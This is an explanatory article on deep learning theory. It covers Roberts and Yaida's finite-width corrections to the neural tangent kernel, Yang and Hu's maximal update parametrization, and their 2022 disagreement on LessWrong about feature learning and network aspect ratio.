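# Daniel A. Roberts on feature learning beyond the infinite-width limit

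## Why very wide networks can stop learning features (to 2020)

Daniel A. Roberts is a physicist who works on the theory of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), a book based on research with the mathematician Boris Hanin, starts from a limitation of very wide networks. Theorists can solve a network's training exactly if they let the number of neurons in each layer grow without bound, but the inner layers then never adapt to the data, whereas those of real networks do. Roberts asks how a theory can describe this adaptation and still keep most of the simplicity of the infinite case.

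### Networks and hidden representations

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function φ, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The width n is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and the depth L is the number of layers.

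Before training, the programmer draws every weight at random, usually from a bell curve centred on zero. The network is then trained by gradient descent. Each step measures the error on some examples with a loss function, computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the step size.

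A hidden layer's representation of an input is the list of the layer's n activations for that input, and the entries are often called features. Before training, the representation is a random scrambling of the input. Feature learning, which Roberts calls representation learning, is the change in these representations during training. For example, Word2Vec learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) plotted Word2Vec's representations of American cities and states, and the two groups separated as training changed the hidden layer.

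Much of modern practice relies on transfer learning. Engineers pretrain a network on a large general collection, such as the ImageNet photographs or the text used to train the language model BERT, then replace its last layer and train on a smaller task. This helps only if the hidden layers learned something during pretraining that random layers lack.

### The neural tangent kernel

The earliest result about very wide networks concerned untrained ones. In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), Radford Neal studied networks with a single hidden layer and random weights. The output of such a network is a sum of many independent random contributions, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as the width grows. The whole network becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. By 2018 several groups had extended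 this result to deep networks.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, asked what happens next, during training. Suppose gradient descent takes one small step on a training input x₀. Every parameter moves, so the output changes at every other input x as well. By the chain rule the change is

Δf(x) ≈ −η c Θ(x, x₀),

where c is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at x₀, and

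Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ)

with the sum running over all parameters θₚ. This Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It is large when the outputs at two inputs respond to the same parameters in the same way, and then a correction at one input carries over to the other.

In an ordinary network, the NTK is random at the start because the weights are random, and it drifts during training because the gradients in its formula depend on the current weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that both the randomness and the drift disappear at infinite width. They used what theorists now call the NTK parametrization, in which every weight starts with variance 1 and each neuron multiplies its weighted sum by 1/√n, where n is the width. A sum of n random terms of either sign grows like √n, so this factor keeps its size steady. As n grows with the depth fixed, the initial NTK averages over more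 neurons, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a non-random function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. More surprisingly, they also proved that in this limit the NTK stays at its initial value over any fixed stretch of training.

A Taylor expansion around the initial parameters shows why:

f(x; θ + Δθ) = f(x; θ) + Σₚ Δθₚ ∂f/∂θₚ + ½ Σₚᵣ Δθₚ Δθᵣ ∂²f/∂θₚ∂θᵣ + …

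Two neighbouring hidden layers of width n have n² weights between them. Under the NTK parametrization, each weight moves by an amount of order 1/n (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024, *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*). The output's sensitivity to each weight is also of order 1/n, so each weight contributes about 1/n² to the change in the output, and the n² contributions add up to a change of order 1. They do not cancel, because gradient descent moves each weight along its own gradient. At the training input, every product Δθₚ ∂f/∂θₚ equals the same factor, −ηc, times a square, so all the products have the same sign.

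The second-derivative terms, by contrast, multiply two tiny movements together, and their total shrinks to zero as n grows. The gradients then hardly change, so the NTK, which is built from them, stays fixed. In this kernel regime, only the first-order term remains, giving a model that is linear in its parameters (though still nonlinear in x), with the initial gradients as its fixed features.

Jacot and colleagues saw the freezing in networks of realistic size. They trained four-layer networks for 200 steps, with ten random starts at each width. At width n = 500 the NTK visibly inflated, while at n = 10,000 it stayed almost fixed.

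### One hidden layer, worked through

A frozen NTK does not by itself say what the hidden activations do. Yang and Hu answered that with a case small enough to do by hand. Take an input x that is a single number, and n hidden neurons with activations aᵢ(x) = φ(uᵢx). The output is

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ aᵢ(x),

and all the uᵢ and vᵢ start as independent draws from a bell curve of variance 1. Now take one step of gradient descent on the input x₀ with learning rate 1. The weight into neuron i changes by

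Δuᵢ = −(c/√n) vᵢ φ′(uᵢx₀) x₀,

and its activation at any input x therefore changes by

Δaᵢ(x) ≈ −(c/√n) x x₀ vᵢ φ′(uᵢx) φ′(uᵢx₀).

On the right-hand side, only 1/√n has a typical size that depends on the width. Up to a constant, each activation therefore moves by 0.1 when n = 100, 0.01 when n = 10,000 and 0.001 when n = 1,000,000, while the activation itself remains of order 1. Taking more steps changes the constant but not the scaling, provided the number of steps does not grow with n.

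Small movements in many neurons could still amount to a reorganised representation, as small movements in many weights amount to a changed output. To check, Yang and Hu looked at the feature kernel,

F(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ(x) aᵢ(x′),

which measures how similar two inputs look to the hidden layer. After the step, F contains its old value, two cross terms that each average an old activation times a change, and an average of products of two changes. The cross terms are at most of order 1/√n and the products of changes are of order 1/n. All of them vanish in the limit. Two inputs that looked alike to the random layer look exactly as alike after training.

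Yet the output has moved. Part of its change comes from the output weights, which shift by Δvᵢ = −(c/√n) aᵢ(x₀) and so contribute −c F(x, x₀), with F at its initial value. The rest comes from the hidden layer:

(1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ Δaᵢ(x) ≈ −c x x₀ (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ² φ′(uᵢx) φ′(uᵢx₀).

Here vᵢ appears squared. Gradient descent has changed each activation in proportion to the output weight that multiplies it, so the n changes add up in the output instead of cancelling, and their sum does not shrink with n. The two contributions together equal −c times the NTK of this network. This also explains a remark by Jacot and colleagues that can seem to contradict Yang and Hu. They noted that individual activations change less as the width grows, but that the collective change is significant and lets the lower layers learn. The lower layers do contribute to the change in the output, but the representation does not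 change in any way that another task could use.

The difference shows up in transfer learning, where we replace the old output weights vᵢ with new random ones, wᵢ. Pretraining then changes the new output by (1/√n) Σᵢ wᵢ Δaᵢ(x), a sum of n terms of size about 1/n. Their signs are random because wᵢ is independent of vᵢ, so the sum is of order 1/√n. At n = 10,000, the same changes Δaᵢ(x) that moved the old output by about 1 move the new one by about 0.01, and this effect vanishes as n goes to infinity.

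Yang and Hu proved the general statement for deep networks in the kernel regime. Suppose an engineer pretrains a network for any fixed number of steps, replaces its last layer with one or more new layers, and trains it on a second task. As n grows, the difference between the result and that of a network with no pretraining goes to zero, whether she trains only the new layers or fine-tunes the whole network. Word2Vec is again the plainest example. In a standard test, the model uses its learned representations to complete analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what". In the kernel limit those representations are random, so the answer is a uniform guess among the 71,291 words of the vocabulary and the accuracy is practically zero.

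Under the theorem, pretraining can still help some methods that keep the pretrained output layer and adapt it, because they preserve the small, aligned changes made during pretraining. The usual method, which puts a new output layer on the pretrained body of the network, gains nothing from pretraining.

### What the limit was good for, and who saw its weakness

None of this made the kernel regime useless. Before 2018 nobody had a general account of how a deep network's output evolves in training, since the loss is a badly behaved function of the parameters. With a fixed NTK the problem becomes linear. For squared error, Jacot and colleagues wrote down the whole course of training: split the initial error on the training data into the principal components of the kernel, and the component with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−λt). Components with large eigenvalues go first, which gives a reason for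 stopping early, before the network fits the noisier ones. If no eigenvalue is zero, training reaches the global minimum. The final prediction, averaged over random starts, is

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y,

where X and Y stand for the training inputs and their targets. This is kernel regression, a method that statisticians understood long before deep learning. Atanasov and colleagues list exact equations for learning curves among the later returns.

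Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found that the agreement also held in finite networks. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, they compared networks of practical size with their first-order Taylor expansions, and the predictions matched closely across several architectures, optimization methods and loss functions. One could have concluded from this that real networks are more or less kernel machines.

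Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued against that conclusion soon after the theory appeared. They called training "lazy" when a model follows its linear approximation throughout, and they showed that laziness doesn't require width. Almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant α, because tiny parameter changes are then enough to fit the data and the gradients barely change. In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, multiplying the output by 1/√n leads to laziness as n grows, while multiplying it by the smaller factor 1/n does not. They trained both kinds of network to imitate a fixed network of three neurons with 100-dimensional inputs. As the width increased, the lazy networks generalized poorly, while the others kept their test error close to zero.

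They then tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened version of the VGG-11 network scored 89.7% on test images with ordinary training and 61.7% when a multiplier of ten million forced it into the lazy regime. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Methods that do not learn their features had reached 82.3% and 84.2%.

Those gaps somewhat overstate how much accuracy networks lose when their features are fixed. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training images, which Chizat and colleagues attributed to a poorly conditioned linear problem that gradient descent solves very slowly. They also cited another group's linearized network, which reached 77.4% with an architecture designed to avoid this problem. The experiment is still hard to reconcile with the idea that laziness explains the success of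 deep learning. Chizat and colleagues claimed that the networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit, though they did not deny that sufficiently wide networks become lazy under the standard initialization. Their claim is compatible with what Lee and colleagues found, because a network can follow its linear approximation closely under one choice of scale and depart from it under another.

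Yang and Hu credited Laurence Aitchison and his co-workers with observing that the NTK lacks feature learning, and called this "a fatal weakness" of the NTK as a model of practical networks. The problem was therefore already known when Roberts and Yaida wrote in 2021 that infinitely wide networks leave their hidden representations random, but researchers disagreed about its cause. Chizat and colleagues had attributed the problem to the scaling, and Yang and Hu proposed a different scaling, the maximal update parametrization (μP), under which features change even at infinite width. Roberts and Yaida attributed it to the infinite width itself. They argued that a neuron summing infinitely many signals loses the subtle correlations with its neighbours that training would otherwise amplify, and they set out to recover those correlations with an expansion in powers of 1/n.

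## Roberts's finite-width theory (2019–2022)

Roberts and Yaida make three criticisms of the infinite-width limit. The first is that hidden representations stay random, which they show happens under Bayesian inference as well as gradient descent. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over networks and updates it on the training data. At infinite width, this update leaves the distribution of the signals in the last hidden layer unchanged, however much data is used.

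The second complaint is that neurons do not interact in the infinite-width limit, so the outputs cannot learn from one another. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten outputs, one per digit. A particular 2 may look a little like a 7, which is useful information about both digits, but in the limit each output learns only from its own targets.

The third is that the result does not depend on the learning algorithm. Each training step changes the output at x by a weighted sum of the values Θ(x, xₐ) over the training inputs xₐ. If the NTK Θ stays fixed during training, the total change is also one such sum, and in general only one choice of weights fits every training target. Any method that fits the training data exactly therefore produces the same function, whatever the loss and the number of steps. In real networks, the choice of algorithm does affect predictions on new inputs.

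### Expanding around infinite width

Several groups had begun studying finite-width networks in 2019. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, used a physicists' method for Gaussian integrals to derive correction terms for the training of wide networks, and tested them empirically. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, described training by a chain of equations. According to *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022), the NTK determines how the output changes, a higher-order kernel determines how the NTK changes, and so on indefinitely. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that the randomness of the NTK in ReLU networks depends on the ratio of depth to width.

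The main step for untrained networks was Yaida's *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019). Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, credited Yaida with the first systematic method for computing finite-width corrections for any depth, width and nonlinearity. The book extends this kind of calculation through the end of training.

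Let f* be the function that a network computes after training. It is random, because it depends on the random initial weights, so the thing to calculate is its probability distribution. Roberts and Yaida write this as a series:

p(f*) = p₀(f*) + p₁(f*)/n + p₂(f*)/n² + …

The first term is the Gaussian answer at infinite width. They calculate the second term and drop the rest. This is perturbation theory, in which physicists solve a problem whose parts do not interact, then add the interactions as small corrections.

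Calculating p₁ requires knowing which terms of the output's Taylor expansion contribute. At infinite width, only the output f and its first derivative do. At order 1/n, the second and third derivatives also contribute, while higher derivatives contribute only at order 1/n² or below. The joint distribution of f and its first three derivatives is nearly Gaussian at the start of training. The book derives this distribution layer by layer, using the statistics of each layer to find those of the next.

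### How the kernel moves

Consider one step of gradient descent on a single training example, with learning rate η and with c again the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Write fₚ, fₚᵣ and fₚᵣₛ for the first, second and third derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. Four combinations matter, each summed over all its indices:

Θ = Σ fₚ fₚ

dNTK = Σ fₚᵣ fₚ fᵣ

ddNTK₁ = Σ fₚᵣₛ fₚ fᵣ fₛ

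ddNTK₂ = Σ fₚₛ fᵣₛ fₚ fᵣ

The step then changes the output, the NTK and the dNTK as follows, up to terms of order 1/n²:

f → f − ηc Θ + ½ η²c² dNTK − ⅙ η³c³ ddNTK₁

Θ → Θ − 2ηc dNTK + η²c² (ddNTK₁ + ddNTK₂)

dNTK → dNTK − ηc (ddNTK₁ + 2 ddNTK₂)

With many training examples, each quantity also carries labels for the inputs, but the structure is the same.

In the first line, −ηcΘ is the usual step of the kernel regime, and the two terms after it correct for the output not being a linear function of the parameters. Feature learning enters in the second line. The dNTK measures, to first order, how the gradients inside the NTK change as the parameters move. It has a factor of 2 because the NTK multiplies two gradients. The ddNTKs add a correction to the change in the NTK and also make the dNTK change. At this order the ddNTKs stay at their initial values, so the otherwise infinite chain of equations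 ends with them.

A small linear network contains nearly all of this. Take one hidden layer of n neurons with no nonlinearity and a single input equal to 1, so that f = (1/√n) Σ uᵢvᵢ. Its NTK is (1/n) Σ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²), which is close to 2 at the start. Working out the sums gives dNTK = 2f/n, ddNTK₁ = 0 and ddNTK₂ = Θ/n, and the updates become

f → f − ηcΘ + η²c² f/n

Θ → Θ − 4ηc f/n + η²c² Θ/n.

For this network they are exact. Suppose n = 100, f = 1, Θ = 2, η = 0.25 and the target is 3. For squared error, c = f − 3 = −2. One step takes the output from 1 to 2.0025 and the NTK from 2 to 2.025. If the target is −1 instead, c = 2 and the NTK falls to 1.985. The NTK therefore depends on the target, unlike the frozen kernel. At n = 10,000, the same steps change the NTK by a hundredth as much.

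### Regression with features that adapt

Roberts and Yaida also strip the mechanism down to a model that need not be a neural network at all. Ordinary linear regression predicts Σⱼ Wⱼ φⱼ(x), where a designer picks the features φⱼ in advance and training sets the weights Wⱼ. They add a small quadratic term:

z(x) = Σⱼ Wⱼ φⱼ(x) + (ε/2) Σⱼₖ Wⱼ Wₖ ψⱼₖ(x),

where ε is a small number and the ψⱼₖ are further fixed functions, which they call meta features. Now ask how the prediction responds to a small change in Wⱼ. In linear regression the answer is φⱼ(x), whatever the weights are. Here it is

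φⱼ(x) + ε Σₖ Wₖ ψⱼₖ(x).

This acts as the feature attached to Wⱼ. It depends on the other weights, which depend on the training data, so the features can now be learned.

Because ε is small, one can solve the model in two stages: fit the linear part first, then correct the weights by an amount of order ε. For this solution, Roberts and Yaida show that the prediction can again take the form of kernel regression,

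f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y,

where K is now the average of the kernel before training and the kernel after it. They call this a nearly-kernel method. It still predicts by comparing a new input with the stored training examples, but its measure of similarity has adapted to their targets.

A model with P weights now needs on the order of P² fixed functions, which raises a worry about overfitting. Roberts and Yaida answer that the number of adjustable weights has not grown. The meta features restrict how the features can change, and if they suit the task, the model might generalize better than linear regression. The book gives no experiment to support this argument. In a neural network, the architecture and the random initial weights determine φ and ψ, which is why they think the choice of architecture matters so much.

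A real finite-width network is slightly more complicated than the quadratic model because the ddNTKs are as large as the dNTK. A consistent description therefore also needs a cubic term, which makes the meta features change during training. In the full solution, the outputs influence one another and different algorithms lead to different trained networks, which resolves the other two complaints.

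### Why depth matters as much as width

The corrections above scale as 1/n for a fixed number of layers. Each layer adds to them, so not just 1/n but the aspect ratio r = L/n has to be small.

The untrained ReLU network is the easiest place to see this. Suppose that the initial weights have the variance that keeps the average squared signal constant from layer to layer. In any particular network, each layer still multiplies the squared signal by a random factor, an average over n neurons with mean 1 and variance 5/n. After L layers the squared signal is a product of L such factors, and its variance relative to the square of its mean is

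(1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1 ≈ 5L/n when L/n is small.

This gives 0.0511 for 10 layers of 1,000 neurons and 0.0513 for 100 layers of 10,000 neurons. The second network is ten times wider but no closer to the infinite-width limit, because it is also ten times deeper.

The dNTK builds up in the same way. It is zero in the first layer, whose signals are linear in that layer's weights, and grows with every later layer. It affects the average network through its correlation with the layer's signals. Relative to the square of the NTK, this correlation is (1/3) L/n for a ReLU network with fixed biases. For tanh, a smooth nonlinearity, two numbers describe the correlation, and one of them is −(1/12) L/n.

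Roberts and Yaida distinguish three regimes:

- As r → 0, the interactions between neurons vanish and the infinite-width solution is accurate. However many layers such a network has, they do not regard it as deep in any useful sense.
- For 0 < r ≪ 1, the neurons interact weakly. The network learns features, and the first correction describes it well. This is the regime in which they place most practical networks.
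- For r ≫ 1, the neurons are strongly coupled. All the terms of the series matter at once, and networks that differ only in their random initial weights behave so differently that no simple description covers them.

The problem appears well before r is large. A ReLU network with 100 layers of 100 neurons has r = 1, but the relative variance of its squared signal is already about 130.

### The trade-off and the best shape

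The ratio that sets the amount of feature learning also sets how much networks vary between random starts, or seeds. Making a network deeper at the same width increases both. Feature learning can improve the average prediction across seeds, but engineers deploy a single network, and an unlucky seed can hurt its predictions more than feature learning helps. The best ratio, r*, should therefore lie somewhere between the extremes.

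Roberts and Yaida estimate it with information theory. Split the output neurons into two groups and ask how much the values in one group reveal about those in the other. This is their mutual information. It is zero at infinite width, where the neurons are independent, and it first rises with r and then falls. For a single input, up to a constant factor, it is

(νr)² − (20 + 3m)(νr)³/6,

where m is the number of outputs and ν measures how fast fluctuations build up with depth. The value of ν is 5 for ReLU and 2/3 for tanh. Setting the derivative to zero gives

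r* = 4 / [(20 + 3m) ν].

For a network with ten outputs, r* is 0.016 with ReLU and 0.12 with tanh. At a width of 1,000, that means about 16 layers with ReLU and 120 with tanh.

These figures are rough. The calculation concerns untrained networks and uses no data, so it cannot determine which shape performs best on a given task. At r*, the cubic term is already two-thirds as large as the quadratic one, and the terms it drops may not be small. The calculation therefore supports only the order of magnitude and the general trend that networks should be shallower when their nonlinearity makes fluctuations grow quickly.

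GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Its aspect ratio is

r = 96/12,288 = 1/128 ≈ 0.008.

By this measure it falls in the middle regime. The first correction is of relative order 0.008 and the second is of order r² ≈ 0.00006, so the first might be enough. If 1/n were the right parameter, the first correction would be 96 times smaller.

The example is only a rough guide. Each of GPT-3's layers contains two blocks in sequence, one that exchanges information between words and one that processes each word separately, and counting each block as a layer doubles r. GPT-3 also has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output and, according to Roberts and Yaida, raise the best ratio. The formula for r* does not apply directly, because it assumes that the number of outputs, m, is small compared with the width, and GPT-3 has about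 50,000 outputs, one for each word or word fragment it can produce.

If r is small enough to justify dropping the later terms, the first correction, which contains all the feature learning, tends to be small too. It can still be 1% or more, because it also depends on the training data and on numerical coefficients. But the theory works best for networks that depart only modestly from the kernel regime, and whether large trained models do so is an empirical question.

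### Limits of the book

Most of the calculations concern multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Roberts and Yaida chose them for teaching and expected the method to carry over to other architectures that have an infinite-width limit. Extensions to transformers, the architecture of GPT-3, came later.

A more serious restriction is that the theory of training fails for ReLU, one of the most popular nonlinearities. For example, if a neuron outputs max(0, x + b) and x + b = 0.1, a training step that lowers b by 0.3 reduces the output by 0.1, to zero, and so does a step that lowers b by 0.6. A Taylor series in the learning rate cannot reproduce this, because its terms depend only on the slope and curvature at the starting point, which are the same whether or not the function has a kink at zero. Roberts and Yaida report that in deep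 ReLU networks the measured change in the NTK shrinks with width n like 1/√n instead of 1/n, so the kernel of a wide ReLU network moves more than their expansion allows. Their results at initialization still hold for ReLU, but their theory of training needs smooth functions such as tanh, or GELU and SWISH, which resemble ReLU without the kink.

Finally, the book contains derivations but almost no data. Roberts and Yaida say that they checked every formula numerically but kept the plots in "the privacy of our own computerized notebooks", reasoning that a reader learns little from two overlapping curves. Anyone with a computer can repeat these checks, but agreement between a formula and a simulated perceptron would confirm only the algebra, not that the first correction accounts for the features that large networks learn in practice.

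## Greg Yang's alternative and the dispute over parametrization (2020–2022)

Greg Yang and Edward Hu, both then at Microsoft, kept the infinite-width limit and changed the parametrization, whereas Roberts and Yaida had used the NTK parametrization with corrections for finite width.

### The same network, scaled differently

Take the network with one hidden layer whose features froze under the NTK parametrization. Replace the factor 1/√n in front of the sum by 1/n, and multiply the learning rate by n:

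f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢx), with learning rate ηn.

The uᵢ and vᵢ still start as independent draws of variance 1. One step on the input x₀ now changes the weight into neuron i by

Δuᵢ = −ηn (c/n) vᵢ φ′(uᵢx₀) x₀ = −ηc vᵢ φ′(uᵢx₀) x₀,

where c is again the loss derivative. The two factors of n cancel, so each activation moves by an amount of order 1 whether the layer has a hundred neurons or a million.

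A linear example shows the effect at infinite width. Let φ(u) = u, x₀ = 1, η = ½ and the target be 1. The output starts at 0 because it averages infinitely many products uᵢvᵢ of random sign. For squared error, this gives c = −1. The step turns uᵢ into uᵢ + ½vᵢ and vᵢ into vᵢ + ½uᵢ. The new output is the average of (uᵢ + ½vᵢ)(vᵢ + ½uᵢ), which is ½ + ½ = 1, the target. The feature kernel, which is the average of the squared activations, rises from 1 to 1.25, whereas under the NTK parametrization it would have stayed at 1.

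Several groups had studied this 1/n scaling for one hidden layer since 2018, calling it the "mean-field limit", and Chizat and colleagues had found that it was not lazy. Yang and Hu extended it to deep networks as the maximal update parametrization, μP. Starting from the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used software library, they divide the output by √n, keep the learning rate constant as the network widens, and multiply the gradient of the first layer's weights by n. Every weight matrix then changes its layer's signals by an amount of order 1, the most it can without making them blow up as n grows.

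### Tensor Programs

Deep networks are harder to analyse because they have large random matrices between their hidden layers. Yang developed a method for analysing them, Tensor Programs, in a series of papers that began in 2019. The n activations of a very wide layer behave like n independent draws from a single distribution, before training and after any fixed number of training steps, so the method tracks the distribution instead of the n numbers. In the linear example, the trained weights are draws of U + ½V and V + ½U, where U and V are independent Gaussian variables, and the output is the expected value of the product of these two sums.

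A tensor program is a computation made of three operations: multiplying a vector by a random matrix or its transpose, applying a function to each entry, and averaging the entries. A whole training run can take this form. Yang's "Master Theorem" gives the infinite-width result of each operation. An average becomes an expected value, and a function applied to each entry becomes the same function of a random variable. By the central limit theorem, multiplying by a random matrix gives a Gaussian variable, plus a correction.

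The correction arises because gradient descent sends errors backwards through the transposed matrix Wᵀ. After one step, the lower layer's activations contain a piece proportional to Wᵀz, where z is the gradient arriving from above. The next forward pass multiplies that piece by W, and entry α of the result is

(WWᵀz)_α = z_α Σ_β W_αβ² + terms from the other entries of z.

Each entry of W has variance 1/n, so the sum of n squares tends to 1 and the first term tends to z_α. The other terms add up to fresh Gaussian noise. A calculation that treated W and Wᵀ as independent would leave out the z_α term.

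These rules are exact, but for most nonlinear networks the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of training steps, so Yang and Hu could check them for only a few steps. The predictions agreed with simulations of networks of width 1,024 and 4,096, averaged over 100 random starts. Linear networks with one hidden layer are an exception. With d inputs and m outputs, the infinite-width μP network trains exactly like a finite one with d + m hidden neurons and a particular non-random start.

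### Either features or a kernel

Yang and Hu then asked what other infinite-width limits are possible. They considered every scaling defined by three kinds of exponent: the power of n that multiplies each layer's weights, the power that sets their initial size, and the power in the learning rate. They call these scalings abc-parametrizations. The class includes the NTK parametrization, the mean-field scaling, PyTorch's default and μP.

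They call a scaling stable if the activations start at order 1 and both the activations and the output stay bounded as n increases, and nontrivial if training changes the output. For each stable scaling, the exponents determine a number ρ ≥ 0 such that training moves the activations in the last hidden layer by about n^(−ρ). The NTK parametrization has ρ = ½ and μP has ρ = 0. By the dichotomy theorem, every stable, nontrivial scaling either learns features (ρ = 0) or is in the kernel regime (ρ > 0), but not both.

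The reason is the curvature of φ. If a neuron's input moves by a vanishing amount, φ is nearly straight over that distance, so doubling the loss derivative doubles the change in the output, as kernel training requires. If the input moves by an amount of order 1, the curvature matters. A function like tanh levels off, so the output can't keep changing in proportion. Yang and Hu proved the theorem for tanh and for a smoothed version of ReLU. They noted that it fails without curvature, because a linear network with one hidden layer, in which only the first layer trains, learns features and also has a fixed kernel.

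PyTorch's default scaling falls in the kernel regime. In a network of width n with learning rate η, one step changes the output by about ηn, so η must shrink like 1/n to keep the output finite. The hidden activations then move by only about 1/√n. In CIFAR-10 tests of networks with two hidden layers, the largest usable learning rate fell like 1/n under the default scaling but stayed constant under μP.

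### Word2Vec and Omniglot

The shortcut for linear networks let Yang and Hu train infinitely wide μP networks on two real tasks. One was Word2Vec's analogy test, on which the kernel limit scores almost zero. After training on text8, the first 100 million characters of a cleaned copy of Wikipedia, μP networks of width 256 and 1,024 scored 41.58% and 42.56%, and the infinite-width network scored 43.31%. After training on a larger extract, the three networks scored 54.24%, 55.69% and 56.45%.

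The other task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network sees one example of each of five characters and must then classify new examples of the same five, so guessing scores 20%. Pretraining adjusts the initial weights so that the network can learn each new task in a few steps of gradient descent. This method keeps the pretrained output layer, so the kernel limit could succeed here, although it must fail on Word2Vec. The kernel limit of a ReLU network reached only 47.82%, compared with 66.42% for the infinite-width μP network, which had no nonlinearity. Finite networks scored 55.34% at width 2, 64.54% at width 8 and 66.21% at width 32, and further widening added almost nothing.

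These results are evidence against the frozen kernel as a model of real networks, but Roberts had also rejected that model. Yang and Hu did not test the kernel with Roberts's finite-width corrections. They also tuned the initial weight sizes in the Omniglot experiment, so by their own account its finite networks, which also learned features, represent the default scaling as well as μP.

### Does the theorem refute Roberts?

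Roberts and Yaida's equations for the NTK and the dNTK are consistent with Yang and Hu's theorem, although one of Yang and Hu's remarks on it seems to rule them out. Yang and Hu write that no higher-order version of kernel training, such as one derived from a Taylor expansion around the initial weights, can be an infinite-width limit. Roberts and Yaida's equations come from such an expansion, but they are not meant as a limit. Their corrections shrink like 1/n at fixed depth, so only the kernel regime remains as the width n goes to infinity, as the theorem predicts. Yang and Hu draw the same distinction for Huang and Yau's chain of equations, which also depends on n and reduces to the ordinary NTK in the limit.

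The theorem also assumes that the depth and the number of training steps stay fixed while the width grows. It therefore does not cover Roberts's limit, in which depth grows in proportion to width, or training whose length grows with width. Yang and Hu cite a toy model in which a large learning rate takes the network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows like the logarithm of the width. They defend the assumption of fixed training time with evidence that, for a given computing budget, training a larger model for less time is better. Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, extended the dichotomy to Adam, the optimizer used to train most large models, but again took only the width to infinity.

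μP does undercut Roberts and Yaida's diagnosis, however. They blamed the loss of feature learning on infinite width itself, and a μP network is infinitely wide and learns features. The loss comes from combining infinite width with a particular scaling and a fixed depth.

### The exchange on LessWrong

In October 2022 the disagreement came up on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. The user jylin04 had posted a summary of the book and recommended it to people working on interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. A commenter objected, citing Yang's papers. Roberts answered the first comment alone, and he and Yaida answered the second together.

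The commenter's main charge was that the NTK parametrization is a poor choice. The commenter argued that if another scaling learns features at any width and also lets engineers reuse settings tuned on small models, then the book only describes the harm done by choosing the wrong scaling, or "shooting yourself in the foot". Roberts replied that this confuses what practitioners should do with what they actually do. Whichever scaling is better, he wrote, practitioners use something close to the NTK parametrization, so anyone who wants to model what they do should study it. He considered which scaling performs better to be an empirical question.

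Yang and Hu's result for PyTorch's default partly supports Roberts, because that scaling also leads to a kernel limit. But engineers who retune the learning rate for each model follow no rule for how it should change with width. In *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, posted the same month, Yaida (2022) acknowledged that practitioners followed neither the NTK parametrization nor μP systematically.

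The commenter also argued that adding parameters should make a system better, so a scaling under which wider networks learn fewer features must be faulty. In the commenter's view, the default scaling shrinks the updates to earlier layers until only the last layer trains. Roberts had already pointed out that all real networks have finite width and learn features under either scaling, and that networks under the NTK parametrization still learn features in the limit if depth grows with width. In the joint reply, he and Yaida added that more parameters do not always help, because making a network deeper at fixed width increases the differences between random seeds and makes training harder, including under μP.

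Neither side was quite right. The "starvation" account is correct for the default scaling with one hidden layer, where Yang and Hu found that the infinite-width limit amounts to training only the output weights. It is wrong for deeper networks, where the matrices between hidden layers still help change the output even though the features stay fixed. Roberts and Yaida's point about depth did not answer the objection, which was about width. The relevant part of their reply was that depth can grow too, so the objection becomes a constraint on the network's shape.

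The commenter's strongest objection was that the theory is most accurate where networks learn features least. A few terms of the series are enough near the kernel limit, but one would need "infeasibly many" far from it, where the commenter believed large models operate. Roberts and Yaida conceded that a smaller aspect ratio means less feature learning. But they argued that successful networks, from simple perceptrons to GPT-3, have aspect ratios of about 0.01 and at most 0.1, which is small enough to drop the later terms. They also cited their estimate of the optimal aspect ratio, which is in the same range.

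Roberts brought safety into the argument in his first reply. He wrote that the network is strongly coupled under μP, so the book's tools, including its formula for the fully trained network, do not apply. He added, with a smiley, that someone who cares about safety might therefore be the one shooting themselves in the foot by choosing μP. The commenter answered that the NTK parametrization seemed predictable only to the extent that it crippled learning. In their joint reply, Roberts and Yaida fell back on the more modest claim that even if the NTK parametrization were irrelevant in practice, their theory would be a solvable model of feature learning that might reveal general principles useful for safety and interpretability.

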